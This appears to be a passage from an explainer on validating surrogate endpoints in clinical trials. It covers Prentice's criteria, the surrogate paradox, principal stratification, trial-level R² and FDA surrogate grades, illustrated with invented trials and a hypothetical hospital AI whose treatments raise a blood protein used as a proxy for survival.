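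Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how demanding the criterion is. Researchers wanted to use the number of advanced cancers as a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without an advanced cancer have almost no risk of dying from the disease, since otherwise screening could still change their death rate. It also has to be narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer have the same death rate whether or not they were in the screening programme. Broadening the definition helps meet the first requirement but tends to make the second harder to meet.

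Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would qualify. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the control group, but deaths from heart disease did not differ as expected. Prentice suggested that the benefit of reducing a risk factor may take many years to appear and may never make up for the earlier damage. If so, two people with the same blood pressure today can face different risks.

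### Why is the main criterion hard to confirm?

A large enough trial can establish the first three conditions, which state that a difference exists, but a significance test cannot establish the main criterion, which states that no difference remains. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) illustrated the problem with a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men. Over about seven years, 8.8 per cent of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 6.9 per cent of those on the drug (p = 0.03).

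Freedman and colleagues then compared men whose cholesterol after one year fell in the same band. The drug's estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.3). This result is consistent with the main criterion, but it is equally consistent with half of the benefit coming through something other than cholesterol. A smaller trial would have been even less likely to detect a remaining effect, so this part of the test is easier to pass with less data.

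Poor measurement can cause the opposite error, in which a good surrogate fails. A person's cholesterol varies, but the analysis used a single reading to represent seven years. Freedman and colleagues point out that adjusting for such a reading leaves part of the drug's effect unexplained even if cholesterol accounts for all of it.

Causes that affect both the surrogate and the outcome would still be a problem in a larger trial with better measurements. Randomisation makes the AI's patients comparable with the doctors' patients as whole groups, but not when the comparison is limited to patients with normal protein, because the treatment influenced who ended up with normal protein.

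Suppose each group has 50 patients with slow tumours, of whom 80 per cent live ten years, and 50 with fast tumours, of whom 40 per cent do. No treatment affects anyone's survival. The doctors' treatments normalise the protein only in the 50 patients with slow tumours, while the AI's normalise it in all 50 patients with slow tumours and 30 with fast ones. Among patients with normal protein, survival is then 80 per cent in the doctors' group and 65 per cent in the AI's. An analyst might conclude that the AI's treatments have a harmful side effect, but survival is lower only because the AI also normalised the protein in patients with a poor prognosis. The protein should be rejected as a surrogate here, but its failure to meet the criterion does not show why it failed.

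Shared causes can also make a useless proxy pass. Suppose the AI's drugs help those 30 patients by a route unrelated to the protein, raising their survival from 40 to 80 per cent. Survival is now 80 per cent among patients with normal protein and 40 per cent among the rest, in both groups, so the main criterion holds exactly. But the protein still has no influence on survival, so a later drug that only normalised it would not save any patients.

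Analysts can adjust only for the shared causes they know about, and *Hard, harder, hardest* notes that the shared causes are often unclear for a new biomarker.

### How much of the effect does the surrogate explain?

Since nobody can prove that the remaining effect is zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed estimating how large it is. Their measure is the proportion of the treatment effect explained:

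proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for S ÷ effect before adjusting)

If the effect disappears after adjustment, the proportion is 1. They suggested accepting a surrogate if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 or 0.75. In the cholestyramine trial the estimate was 0.50, but the interval ran from 0.07 to 5.91, so the result showed little more than that cholesterol explained some of the benefit.

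The interval is wide because the measure divides by the effect on the true outcome, which most trials estimate imprecisely. According to Freedman and colleagues, that effect should be at least four times its standard error. In the cholestyramine trial it was about 2.1 times its standard error, so a trial meeting their standard would have needed roughly 13,000 men, assuming the same effect. Even at four standard errors, a surrogate that explains the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome would have only about a one in four chance of passing the 0.75 threshold.

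Few treatments have such clear effects. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, note that researchers who have measured the true effect so precisely may not need a surrogate. They would need it for the next treatment, and would then have to assume that the relation between the surrogate and the true endpoint stays the same.

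Buyse and Molenberghs calculated the proportion explained in a trial of interferon in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease. The surrogate was losing two lines on a reading chart by six months, and the true endpoint was losing three lines by one year. The early loss predicted the later one very well. Of the patients who had the early loss, 80 per cent went on to the later one, against 17 per cent of the others. Yet the proportion explained was only 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Ten times as many patients with the same pattern of results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

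Values below 0 or above 1 aren't just sampling errors. The adjusted effect is not a part of the unadjusted one, so it can be larger or have the opposite sign. For continuous measurements with a normal distribution, Buyse and Molenberghs derived a simple formula:

proportion explained = ρ × (effect on S ÷ effect on Y)

Here ρ is the correlation between S and Y among patients on the same treatment, and both effects are measured in standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.9 and a drug improves the surrogate by 0.6 standard deviations and the outcome by 0.3, the surrogate "explains" 180 per cent of the drug's effect on the outcome. The formula combines how well the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome with the relative size of the two treatment effects. Buyse and Molenberghs therefore recommended reporting the two separately, and estimating the relation between the effects from many trials.

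The proportion also depends on the scale. Freedman and colleagues give a case in which the same results yield a proportion of 50 per cent using the logarithm of the odds and 73 per cent using the excess odds.

### The surrogate paradox in 100 patients

The surrogate paradox can occur even without a harmful side effect like the one in CAST. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), who named the paradox, showed in *Criteria for surrogate end points* that it can arise even when the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome.

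In this hypothetical example, we can observe each of 100 patients both with and without a treatment. In 80 of them, the treatment moves the surrogate S from 0 to 1, but S doesn't affect their survival, and half survive either way. In the other 20, the treatment moves S from 1 to 0, and they survive only if S is 1.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with S = 1 | 20, of whom 20 survive (100%) | 80, of whom 40 survive (50%) |
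| Patients with S = 0 | 80, of whom 40 survive (50%) | 20, of whom none survive (0%) |
| All survivors | 60 | 40 |

The treatment raises the number of patients with a good surrogate value (S = 1) from 20 to 80. Patients with S = 1 survive more often than those with S = 0, both with and without the treatment, and the treatment affects survival only through S. Yet the number of survivors falls from 60 to 40, because the treatment improves S in people who gain nothing from the improvement and worsens it in people who need a good value to survive.

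Prentice's main criterion fails here. Among patients with S at 1, survival is 100 per cent without the treatment and 50 per cent with it. Among those with S at 0, it is 50 per cent without the treatment and zero with it. An analyst with survival data would notice this 50-point gap at both values of the surrogate. The proportion explained would also be a warning, because the treatment lowers survival by 20 points before adjustment for the surrogate and by 50 points after it, which gives 1 − 50/20, or −1.5. Both warnings require survival data, and a hospital that had only the surrogate would see it improve in 60 more patients per hundred.

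In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described the conditions that make the paradox possible. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) restates them as questions about any proposed surrogate. Could the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as encainide did? Could a shared cause produce the correlation between surrogate and outcome? Could the treatment change the surrogate in some people when the outcome depends on the surrogate only in others, as in the 100 patients?

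If the answer to all of these questions is "probably not", there is more reason to trust the direction of the result. Answering them requires background knowledge of the disease, and a "yes" does not prove that the surrogate will mislead. The question about different people seems the easiest to overlook, because the average effect on the surrogate doesn't help answer it.

### Can the paradox survive the main criterion?

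The main criterion rules out the paradox when the surrogate has only two values. The effect on Y equals (p₁ − p₀) times the effect on S, so if the surrogate is associated with better survival and the treatment raises the surrogate, survival must rise. MacCormick and colleagues write that Prentice's criteria do not exclude the paradox, which is correct for surrogates with more than two values.

Suppose doctors score heart function as 0, 5 or 10. Ten-year survival is 10, 80 and 90 per cent at these scores, whether or not the patient receives a drug, so the main criterion holds exactly. The drug changes how many patients have each score.

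| Score | Survival at that score | Patients without the drug | Patients with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 80% | 80 | 10 |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | 60 |
| Average score | | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Survivors per 100 | | 74 | 65 |

The average score improves by 1.5 points while nine more patients die. The average gives the same weight to a rise from 5 to 10, which adds little to a patient's chance of survival, and a fall from 5 to 0, which is usually fatal.

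Buyse and Molenberghs constructed a similar case in which a treatment changes a three-level surrogate and the main criterion holds, but the changes cancel out, so exactly 56 per cent of patients in each group have the outcome. Prentice had foreseen such cases and added a condition to exclude them. He expected the condition to be harmless in most trials, but wrote that researchers should justify it from what they know about how risk varies with the surrogate.

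A stricter set of conditions does guarantee the direction. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates a version that Parast and colleagues published in 2024:

- In each group, higher values of the surrogate go with better outcomes.
- For every threshold, at least as many treated as untreated patients have a surrogate value above it.
- At each value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

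The heart drug violates the condition on thresholds, because the share of patients scoring above 0 falls from 90 to 70 per cent. Researchers could see this in the scores before any patient died, so they should compare the whole distribution of a surrogate, not just its average. In the example of the 100 patients, the condition on thresholds holds, but treated patients do worse at each value of S, which is a different violation. Researchers can detect that only by following patients to the true outcome.

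When a new trial measures only the surrogate, researchers must borrow the missing information from earlier studies. Statisticians are still examining how safe this is. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites 2025 work by Hsiao and colleagues on what happens to the surrogate paradox when the new study differs from the earlier ones by a specified amount.

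### Principal stratification

Comparing patients who have the same surrogate value is problematic because the treatment helped determine that value. In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a method called principal stratification to avoid this problem. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the treatment and one without it, and the method groups patients by this pair of values. One group contains everyone whose protein would be normal only with the treatment, and another contains everyone whose protein would be normal either way.

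These groups, called principal strata, exist before anyone receives the treatment, much like groups based on age or sex, so it is fair to compare treated with untreated patients in the same stratum. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that Frangakis and Rubin called a measurement a principal surrogate if the treatment had no effect on the outcome in patients whose measurement it did not change.

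Nobody can tell which stratum a patient belongs to, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, and researchers observe only one of the two surrogate values. The results for the 100 patients fit the original account and a very different one equally well.

| Effect of treatment on S | Original account: patients, survivors without → with treatment | Alternative account: patients, survivors without → with treatment |
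|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 0 to 1 | 80 patients, 40 → 40 | 60 patients, 30 → 30 |
| Lowers it from 1 to 0 | 20 patients, 20 → 0 | None |
| Leaves it at 1 | None | 20 patients, 20 → 10 |
| Leaves it at 0 | None | 20 patients, 10 → 0 |

In the original account, all the harm comes from lowering S. In the alternative, the treatment never lowers S but kills 20 patients in some other way. Both accounts produce the same number of survivors at each value of S, with and without treatment, so even a trial with millions of patients could not distinguish them. A doctor would want to know which is true, because in the original account a test that identified the patients whose S would fall could prevent the harm, while in the alternative the doctor would have to look for a toxic effect.

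S is a principal surrogate in the original account because every patient's S changes, yet the treatment still kills 20 people. The paradox can therefore still occur with a principal surrogate, as Chen and colleagues also found.

Researchers can make progress by adding assumptions, such as that the treatment never lowers S in anyone, which would rule out the original account. *Hard, harder, hardest* points out that such assumptions about individuals generally can't be tested, although some have consequences that a trial can check. It also describes an easier case, in which every untreated patient has the same surrogate value. That is plausible if the surrogate is the blood level of a substance that only the drug produces. A patient's value with treatment then determines their stratum, but researchers still don't know which untreated patients would have reached a high level with treatment.

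Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. In a panel discussion recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen gave the example of people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine, and objected that researchers have no idea who these people are or who they would be in the next population. Devan Mehrotra replied that his team had planned the main analysis of a landmark vaccine trial around such a group because they expected the vaccine to be less likely to prevent infection. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* also takes the sceptical view, arguing that no real experiment could refute the assumptions the method needs.

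Principal strata can be a sensible way to study how a vaccine works, but they are less suitable for certifying a treatment policy, because the certification would depend on an assumption we could not check even with complete survival data.

### What the criteria are still good for

Prentice's criteria work better for rejecting surrogates than for approving them. MacCormick and colleagues make the same point and add that a rejection also requires enough data. CAST gave clear grounds for rejecting extra heartbeats as a surrogate for survival. If survival had depended only on these beats, suppressing them with encainide or flecainide would have reduced deaths. It did not, so the main criterion did not hold for those drugs.

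Under the criteria, anyone defending the hospital's proxy has to argue that a patient with a given protein reading has the same prospects whether the AI or the doctors chose the treatment. If the AI chooses among thirty drugs, the claim has to hold for the whole mixture, and one toxic drug that the AI uses often would be enough to make it false. Trials may support the claim, but Prentice thought that researchers would usually need biological arguments as well. He allowed that a surrogate established for one screening programme might serve for similar ones, and the same argument could cover an AI that uses familiar drugs in familiar patients. Forecasts that combine several early signals into a surrogate index rely on a similar condition, so they need the same kind of defence.

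The hospital can start testing its claim well before ten years are up. Prentice's version for survival times requires the treatment groups to have equal death rates at every moment of follow-up among patients with the same surrogate history. After two years, the hospital could compare death rates between the AI's and the doctors' patients whose protein readings had followed the same course. If the AI's patients were dying clearly faster, the hospital could no longer use the protein to predict a survival gain, and it would have reason to look for a toxic drug or a difference in the kinds of patients who reached those readings. Equal death rates would rule out large early harms, but not harms that take longer to appear.

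## How can past trials show that a proxy predicts benefit?

Prentice's main criterion applies to a single trial, but a single trial cannot confirm it. Researchers can instead check across many finished trials how well the effect on the proxy predicted the effect on the true outcome. If drugs that changed the proxy more also extended survival more, a new drug's effect on the proxy is some guide to its effect on survival. The statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes published a method for this in 1997, and Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and others published a related one in 2000.

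Weir and Taylor explain that this approach works without knowing how the proxy influences the outcome, because it uses only the relation between the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome. But a strong relation doesn't prove that the proxy lies on the causal path, as Buyse and colleagues point out. The comparison between trials is observational, even though each trial is randomised, because nobody assigns drugs to trials at random.

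### Patients and trials

The method produces two separate figures. Individual-level association is how well the proxy predicts the true outcome from one patient to the next, among patients on the same treatment. Trial-level surrogacy is how well the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the true outcome from one intervention to the next. Analysts calculate trial-level surrogacy as follows:

1. In each trial, compare the randomised groups to estimate the effect on the proxy, a, and the effect on the true outcome, b.
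2. Estimate how much a and b each vary between trials, and how far they vary together.
3. Calculate R² = covariance(a, b)² ÷ (variance(a) × variance(b)).

R² is the share of the variation in the true effects that the proxy effects account for. At 1, the proxy effect predicts the true effect perfectly, and at 0 it is useless as a linear predictor.

A simple model shows why a proxy can do well on individual-level association and badly on trial-level surrogacy. Suppose each patient's proxy and outcome both equal the patient's prognosis, and treatment adds *a* to the proxy and *b* to the outcome. Among patients given the same drug, *a* and *b* are constants, so the proxy predicts the outcome perfectly whatever their values. But if *a* and *b* are unrelated from one drug to the next, the trial-level R² is zero. The opposite can happen with a noisy proxy. A single blood pressure reading, for example,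 may be a poor predictor of one person's outcome, but the noise averages out over thousands of patients.

Tumour clearance in breast cancer comes close to the model, since it is an excellent predictor for individual patients but has a trial-level R² of 0.03. In rectal cancer, a meta-analysis of 25 trials and nearly 12,000 patients by Sugumar and colleagues also found no trial-level association between tumour clearance and survival, according to The ASCO Post's *Reevaluating Pathologic Complete Response as a Surrogate for Survival in Rectal Cancer*. Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* (2025) suggests that clearing the main tumour may not reflect what a drug does to tiny deposits elsewhere in the body. Buyse and colleagues regard such biological explanations as possible but unnecessary, because shared prognosis and later treatment are enough to produce the gap between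 patient-level and trial-level results.

### A worked example

The following ten trials are invented. Each compared a different drug with standard care, using the hospital's blood protein as the proxy and ten-year survival as the true outcome. We assume the trials were so large that sampling error is negligible.

| Drug | Extra patients with normal protein, per 100 | Extra patients alive at ten years, per 100 |
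|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | −1.0 |
| C | 6 | 2.5 |
| D | 8 | 3.0 |
| E | 10 | 1.5 |
| F | 12 | 5.0 |
| G | 14 | 3.5 |
| H | 16 | 4.5 |
| I | 18 | 8.0 |
| J | 20 | 6.5 |

The straight line that fits these results best is:

effect on survival = −1.0 + 0.4 × effect on protein

R² is 0.79, so differences in the drugs' effects on the protein account for 79 per cent of the variation in their effects on survival. A drug's effect on survival typically differs from the value predicted by the line by about 1.3 survivors per hundred (the residual standard deviation).

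The hospital's AI raised the share of patients with normal protein by 15 percentage points. If its policy follows the same pattern as these drugs, the line predicts 5.0 extra survivors per hundred patients. This is close to the 4.5 the hospital got by multiplying, but the new estimate is based on randomised effects on survival rather than on a correlation.

A new drug won't fall exactly on the line, so the prediction needs an interval. For an effect x on the protein, the standard formula for a 95 per cent prediction interval is:

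predicted effect ± 2.31 × 1.33 × √(1 + 1/10 + (x − 11)²/330)

The multiplier 2.31 comes from the t distribution for ten trials, 11 is the average protein effect, and 330 is the sum of squared distances from that average. At x = 15 the interval runs from 1.7 to 8.3 extra survivors per hundred. The whole interval is above zero, so the hospital could predict a benefit, but it couldn't tell whether the benefit would be small or large.

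Measuring the protein in more patients would not narrow this interval. The statistician Mitchell Gail and his colleagues raised this objection, which Sofeu and Rondeau (2020) describe in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*. Unless R² is exactly 1, some uncertainty about the true effect remains however large the new trial is. In a trial that measures survival directly, recruiting more people can make the uncertainty as small as desired.

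### The surrogate threshold effect

Tomasz Burzykowski and Buyse proposed a more practical summary in 2006, the surrogate threshold effect. It is the smallest effect on the proxy that predicts a benefit on the true outcome at a stated confidence. On a graph, this is where the lower edge of the prediction interval for the effect on the true outcome crosses zero.

For the ten invented drugs, the line crosses zero at 2.5 points, so the best guess is that a drug with a larger effect on the protein helps patients. The lower edge of the interval crosses zero at 10.5 points. A drug that normalises the protein in an extra 8 patients per hundred would therefore probably help, but the interval would still include a harmful effect.

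The AI's estimated effect of 15 points is above the threshold of 10.5. But with 500 patients in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 21. The cautious rule is to compare the threshold with the less favourable end, and 9 is too low to pass. With the same percentages, the hospital would need roughly 950 patients in each group to pass.

*Disease-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival in adjuvant trials* applies this rule to pancreatic cancer. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. The paper measures effects with hazard ratios, which compare event rates in two groups, so a value below 1 favours the new treatment. It derives a threshold of 0.96 from 20 trials. To predict longer survival with 95 per cent confidence, a new trial would need a confidence interval for its disease-free survival hazard ratio that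 lies entirely below 0.96. That threshold seems lenient, given that R² was 0.80 with an interval from 0.49 to 0.99.

### Sampling error

Real trials are far smaller than the invented ones. With 500 patients in each group, the standard error of a difference in ten-year survival is about 3 percentage points, as large as the variation between the ten drugs. This noise can hide a real relation between the drugs' effects on the protein and their effects on survival. It can also create a false one, because the same patients supply both estimates. If one group has by chance more people with slow tumours, it will look better on both the protein and survival even if the drugs do nothing.

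Daniels and Hughes dealt with this by modelling two layers of variation. Each trial's estimates scatter around that trial's true effects, with errors that may be correlated, and the true effects themselves vary from trial to trial. The analyst wants the relation between the true effects on the proxy and those on the outcome. Fitting the model requires the correlation between the errors, which trial reports rarely give. Bujkiewicz and colleagues show how to recover it from published tests of Prentice's criteria when patients' records are unavailable.

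Correcting for sampling error can show how little information the trials contain. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* analyses nine trials with 1,075 patients. The individual-level correlation between disease-free and overall survival was 0.89, with a narrow interval. At the trial level, R² was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.34 to 1.00) before the correction. It rose to 0.89 afterwards, but the interval ran from 0 to 1, so the nine small trials could not rule out any possible value.

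Analysts can also test the predictions by hiding the true effect in one trial, predicting it from that trial's proxy effect and the other trials, and checking whether the observed result falls inside the predicted interval. Bujkiewicz and colleagues, following Daniels and Hughes, repeat this for every trial. In the invented set, leaving out drug I gives a prediction of 5.6 extra survivors and an interval from 2.4 to 8.8, which includes the actual 8.0. All ten drugs pass, but the test covers only drugs that somebody chose to include in the set.

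### Colon cancer

The best-known success comes from trials of drug treatment after colon cancer surgery. In 2005 the statistician Daniel Sargent and his colleagues pooled the records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomised trials to test whether disease-free survival after three years could replace overall survival after five. The hazard ratios for the two measures had a correlation of 0.92 (an R² of about 0.85). In 23 of 25 comparisons, significance tests on the two measures gave the same result.

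The course of the disease helps explain this. Four-fifths of the recurrences came within three years, and the median time from recurrence to death was 12 months. Of the patients whose cancer had returned by three years, 91 per cent died before five years. A drug that prevented an early recurrence therefore usually prevented a death soon afterwards. But Sargent's group warned that a trial with a barely significant gain in disease-free survival might not show a significant gain in overall survival.

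Saad and Buyse (2020), in *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, accept the proxy for stage III disease, in which the cancer has reached the lymph nodes, but find the results for the earlier stage II less convincing. They also discuss fragments of tumour DNA in the blood, a real counterpart to the hospital's protein. Patients with less of this DNA tend to do better, but in 2020 nobody had validated it as a surrogate in this setting.

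By then patients were living longer after a recurrence, which could have weakened the relation between disease-free survival and overall survival. Yin, Salem and colleagues (2022) tested it again in *Reevaluating disease-free survival as an endpoint vs overall survival in stage III*, using 18,396 patients from nine trials. R² was 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) in a linear regression and 0.92 (0.83 to 1.00) in a model of both outcomes jointly. It increased with longer follow-up of survival. Three of the trials tested newer biological drugs, and their results were consistent with the rest, though three is a small number of trials for judging a new type of drug.

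This validation needed tens of thousands of patients whose true outcomes were already known. The nine trials ran between 1998 and 2009, so a paper published in 2022 describes treatments from at least 13 years earlier. The hospital would face a longer delay, because trials with ten-year survival results had to start more than ten years ago. If its protein test is new, it may have no such trials.

### Weaker results elsewhere

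Most cancer surrogates have not done as well. *Clinical Trial Endpoints in Metastatic Cancer* (Goldberg, Adams and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey by Haslam and colleagues of validation studies across many cancers, which generally found that trial-level correlations with survival were low at best. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) covers 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates, all in colorectal cancer. The median R² was 0.92 for disease-free survival after surgery, but in advanced disease it was 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for the share of patients whose tumours shrank.

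Researchers have also tested the number of advanced cancers, the surrogate that Prentice discussed for cancer screening. Across the 57 trials in *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, the effect of screening on late-stage cancers had a correlation of 0.69 with its effect on deaths from the cancer. That is an R² of about 0.48, so the effect on late-stage cancers leaves roughly half of the variation in the effect on deaths unexplained.

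Analyzing individual patients' records instead of published summaries doesn't always show that a surrogate predicts benefit better. *Recurrence-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival after neoadjuvant chemotherapy* objects that the studies in Haslam's survey used summaries. The objection has some merit, since records let analysts check the data and define outcomes consistently. But the largest analysis of progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer used records for 16,762 patients and still found only a modest relation with overall survival.

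### When the relation changes

The clearest case of a surrogate losing its validity is progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer. Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.98 between treatment effects on progression-free and overall survival in ten trials with 1,744 patients, from the period when fluorouracil-based drugs were the only treatment after progression. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46, and the confidence intervals don't overlap.

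Goldberg and colleagues attribute much of the fall to longer survival after progression. In most of the later trials, more than half of the patients received further treatment, and the median patient lived longer after progression than before it. On average, a drug's effect on survival is its effect on time to progression plus any difference in survival afterwards. Suppose gains in time to progression vary between trials with a standard deviation of 2 months, and differences in survival after progression vary independently with a standard deviation of half a month. R² is then 4 ÷ (4 + 0.25), or 0.94. If better later treatments raise the second standard deviation to 2 months, R² falls to 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.5, even though the drugs' effects on progression haven't changed.

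Twelve of the 22 trials tested newer drugs that block blood vessel growth or a growth signal, which could have explained the result. But the relation was no stronger when the analysts looked only at trials of biological drugs. Goldberg and colleagues expect that highly effective drugs for carefully selected patients could restore it, which is plausible but untested. They still prefer progression-free survival as the main measure in most trials of initial treatment, partly because patients with longer progression-free survival tend to keep a better quality of life. This link is a reason to value delaying progression for its own sake, and a trial could check it by measuring quality of life.

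A new drug can break the relation more abruptly. An eleventh drug, added to the invented set, normalises the protein in an extra 20 patients per hundred but damages the heart, so 4 fewer patients per hundred survive. The line fitted to the first ten drugs would have predicted 7.0 extra survivors per hundred, with an interval from 3.4 to 10.6. Including the eleventh drug reduces R² from 0.79 to 0.11.

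The prediction interval was correct for drugs like the first ten, but the eleventh drug was different. The method therefore depends on the choice of intervention class, which is the set of interventions that the analyst assumes share one relation between proxy effects and true effects. Narrowing the class makes it less likely to mix drugs that work differently, but may leave too few trials to estimate anything. In the pancreatic cancer analysis, including only trials that compared drugs with observation alone lowered R² from 0.80 to about 0.7.

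Analysts can also change which trials belong to the class after seeing the results. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with too much of one growth receptor, Buyse and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 for disease-free survival from eight trials, but only after excluding one outlier. Although there may be good reasons to exclude a trial, the next drug could also be an outlier, and a researcher who sees only the proxy couldn't tell in advance.

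### How high must R² be?

Regulators haven't set an official cutoff for a valid surrogate, according to Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*. Researchers therefore choose their own, and their labels conflict. Goldberg and colleagues mention 0.75 as a common minimum. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, an analysis of lung cancer, grades anything above 0.5 as "good". Progression-free survival in advanced colorectal cancer has a median of 0.55, so it would be good on the lung cancer scale even though it falls below the 0.75 minimum.

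Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses treatments for the public health insurance system, has a stricter rule based on the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between the effects. It accepts a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the interval is at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) and rejects it if the upper end is no higher than 0.7 (an R² of 0.49). Otherwise the surrogate's validity is unclear, but IQWiG may still accept a particular result if the drug's effect on the proxy exceeds the surrogate threshold effect. The last column below applies the two correlation limits to published estimates.

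| Proxy | Trials | R² (95% confidence interval) | By IQWiG's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival, colon cancer, joint model (Yin and colleagues) | 9 | 0.92 (0.83–1.00) | Valid |
| The same, linear regression | 9 | 0.82 (0.67–0.98) | Unclear |
| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67–1.00) | Unclear |
| Disease-free survival, pancreatic cancer | 20 | 0.80 (0.49–0.99) | Unclear |
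| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer | 22 | 0.46 (0.24–0.68) | Unclear |
| Tumour clearance, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00–0.25) | Not valid |

Even the colon cancer surrogate passes or fails depending on the statistical model. Most of the others are unclear, including two with estimates as different as 0.85 and 0.46. The rule's strictness is defensible, because few trials and wide intervals leave the question open, but the rule can't settle many disputes.

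A looser rule validates more weak surrogates. Ge and colleagues tested one that a research team had used to support a surrogate in multiple myeloma. The surrogate was the absence of cancer cells detectable by a sensitive test. For full validation, at least one of two estimates of R² must exceed 0.8, neither may fall below 0.7, and the lower confidence limit must exceed 0.6. The team also required a strong individual-level association. In simulations with 10 to 30 trials, the rule validated about a quarter of surrogates whose true R² was only 0.65. It also failed to validate more than a quarter of those whose true R² was 0.95.

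The same rule has a lower grade, "reasonably likely", which requires only individual-level association. Almost every simulated surrogate reached at least this grade, even when the true individual-level association was zero. The usual estimate of that association was several times too high, perhaps because patients who live longer have more time to be counted as responders. Ge and colleagues applied the method to 11 real myeloma trials, with progression-free survival as the true outcome, and found an R² of 0.68 (interval 0.28 to 0.89).

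Another weakness of any fixed cut-off is that R² depends on which drugs researchers happened to test. If they had tested only drugs C to H from the invented set, R² would be 0.39 instead of 0.79, even though those six drugs lie slightly closer to their own best line. R² falls because the drugs' effects on the protein cover a narrower range, so the same proxy has less variation to explain. The myeloma trials had this problem because their effects were all rather similar. The surrogate threshold effect is more useful for deciding about a particular drug because it is in the proxy's units and can be compared directly with the new result, but it depends just as much on the choice of intervention class.

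### New studies and new populations

Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate the probability that a treatment is harmful in a new study that has measured only the proxy and may differ from earlier studies. They call this the "resilience probability", although a higher value means harm is more likely. From the completed studies, they estimate a typical curve linking the proxy to the outcome in each treatment group, and how much that curve varies between studies. They then generate many plausible curves for the new study and count how often the treatment is harmful.

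The shape of the curve strongly affects the estimated probability of harm. In one simulation where the true probability was about 8 per cent, flexible curves gave an average estimate of 8 per cent, while straight lines gave 84 per cent.

Hsiao and Parast also tried the method on real data from schizophrenia trials, using a short symptom questionnaire as the proxy for a longer one. They treated each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study and held back two of these studies. The estimated probability of harm was 0.15 for the psychiatrist whose patients had done worse on the drug by the longer questionnaire, and 0.02 for the other. The method ranked the two correctly, but both standard errors were above 0.3, so it could not reliably tell them apart. The method also assumes that the new study's curve varies in the same way as the old ones, which a drug with a new side effect could violate.

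*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* presents a method for judging a proxy in a new population when researchers know only characteristics such as age and medical history for that population. The method uses data from a trial that measured both the proxy and the outcome. As with principal strata, many accounts of individual benefit fit the trial equally well, so the method scores the proxy under the least favourable account it allows. A score above zero means that individual effects on a rescaled version of the proxy and on the outcome tend to go together under all of those accounts. A score of zero means that the data can't support the proxy, though the proxy may still be good.

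This is a cautious way to extend a surrogate, but it requires the original trial to have included every type of patient in the new population. It also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would have the same distribution of results in the trial and the new population, both with and without the treatment. A hospital could use it to extend a familiar treatment to an older or sicker population if the trial included some such patients. It can't be used for a drug that the trial never tested, because there are no results to carry over.

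## How often were regulators right to accept a proxy?

Few proxies are as well supported as disease-free survival in colon cancer, and regulators often have to decide with much less evidence. The FDA therefore grades surrogates and requires more evidence later when the grade is low.

### What each grade permits

A "candidate" surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating, according to AgencyIQ's *Surrogate endpoints*, so a company can't win approval with it. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but, as AgencyIQ's *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* explains, too little clinical data to count as validated. It can support accelerated approval, which requires the company to run another trial. A "validated" surrogate "is known to predict clinical benefit", in the words of US law. It can support traditional approval without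 the company having to show that patients live longer or feel better.

The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* lists the surrogates the agency accepts. Each entry gives the disease, the type of patient and how the drug works, so it roughly defines an intervention class. Traditional approval can be based on the amount of HIV in the blood for antiviral drugs, LDL cholesterol for lipid-lowering drugs, and blood pressure for drugs of any mechanism. Amyloid plaque supports only accelerated approval, and only for antibodies. The FDA still decides case by case, and warns companies not to assume that a surrogate accepted in one setting will be accepted in another.

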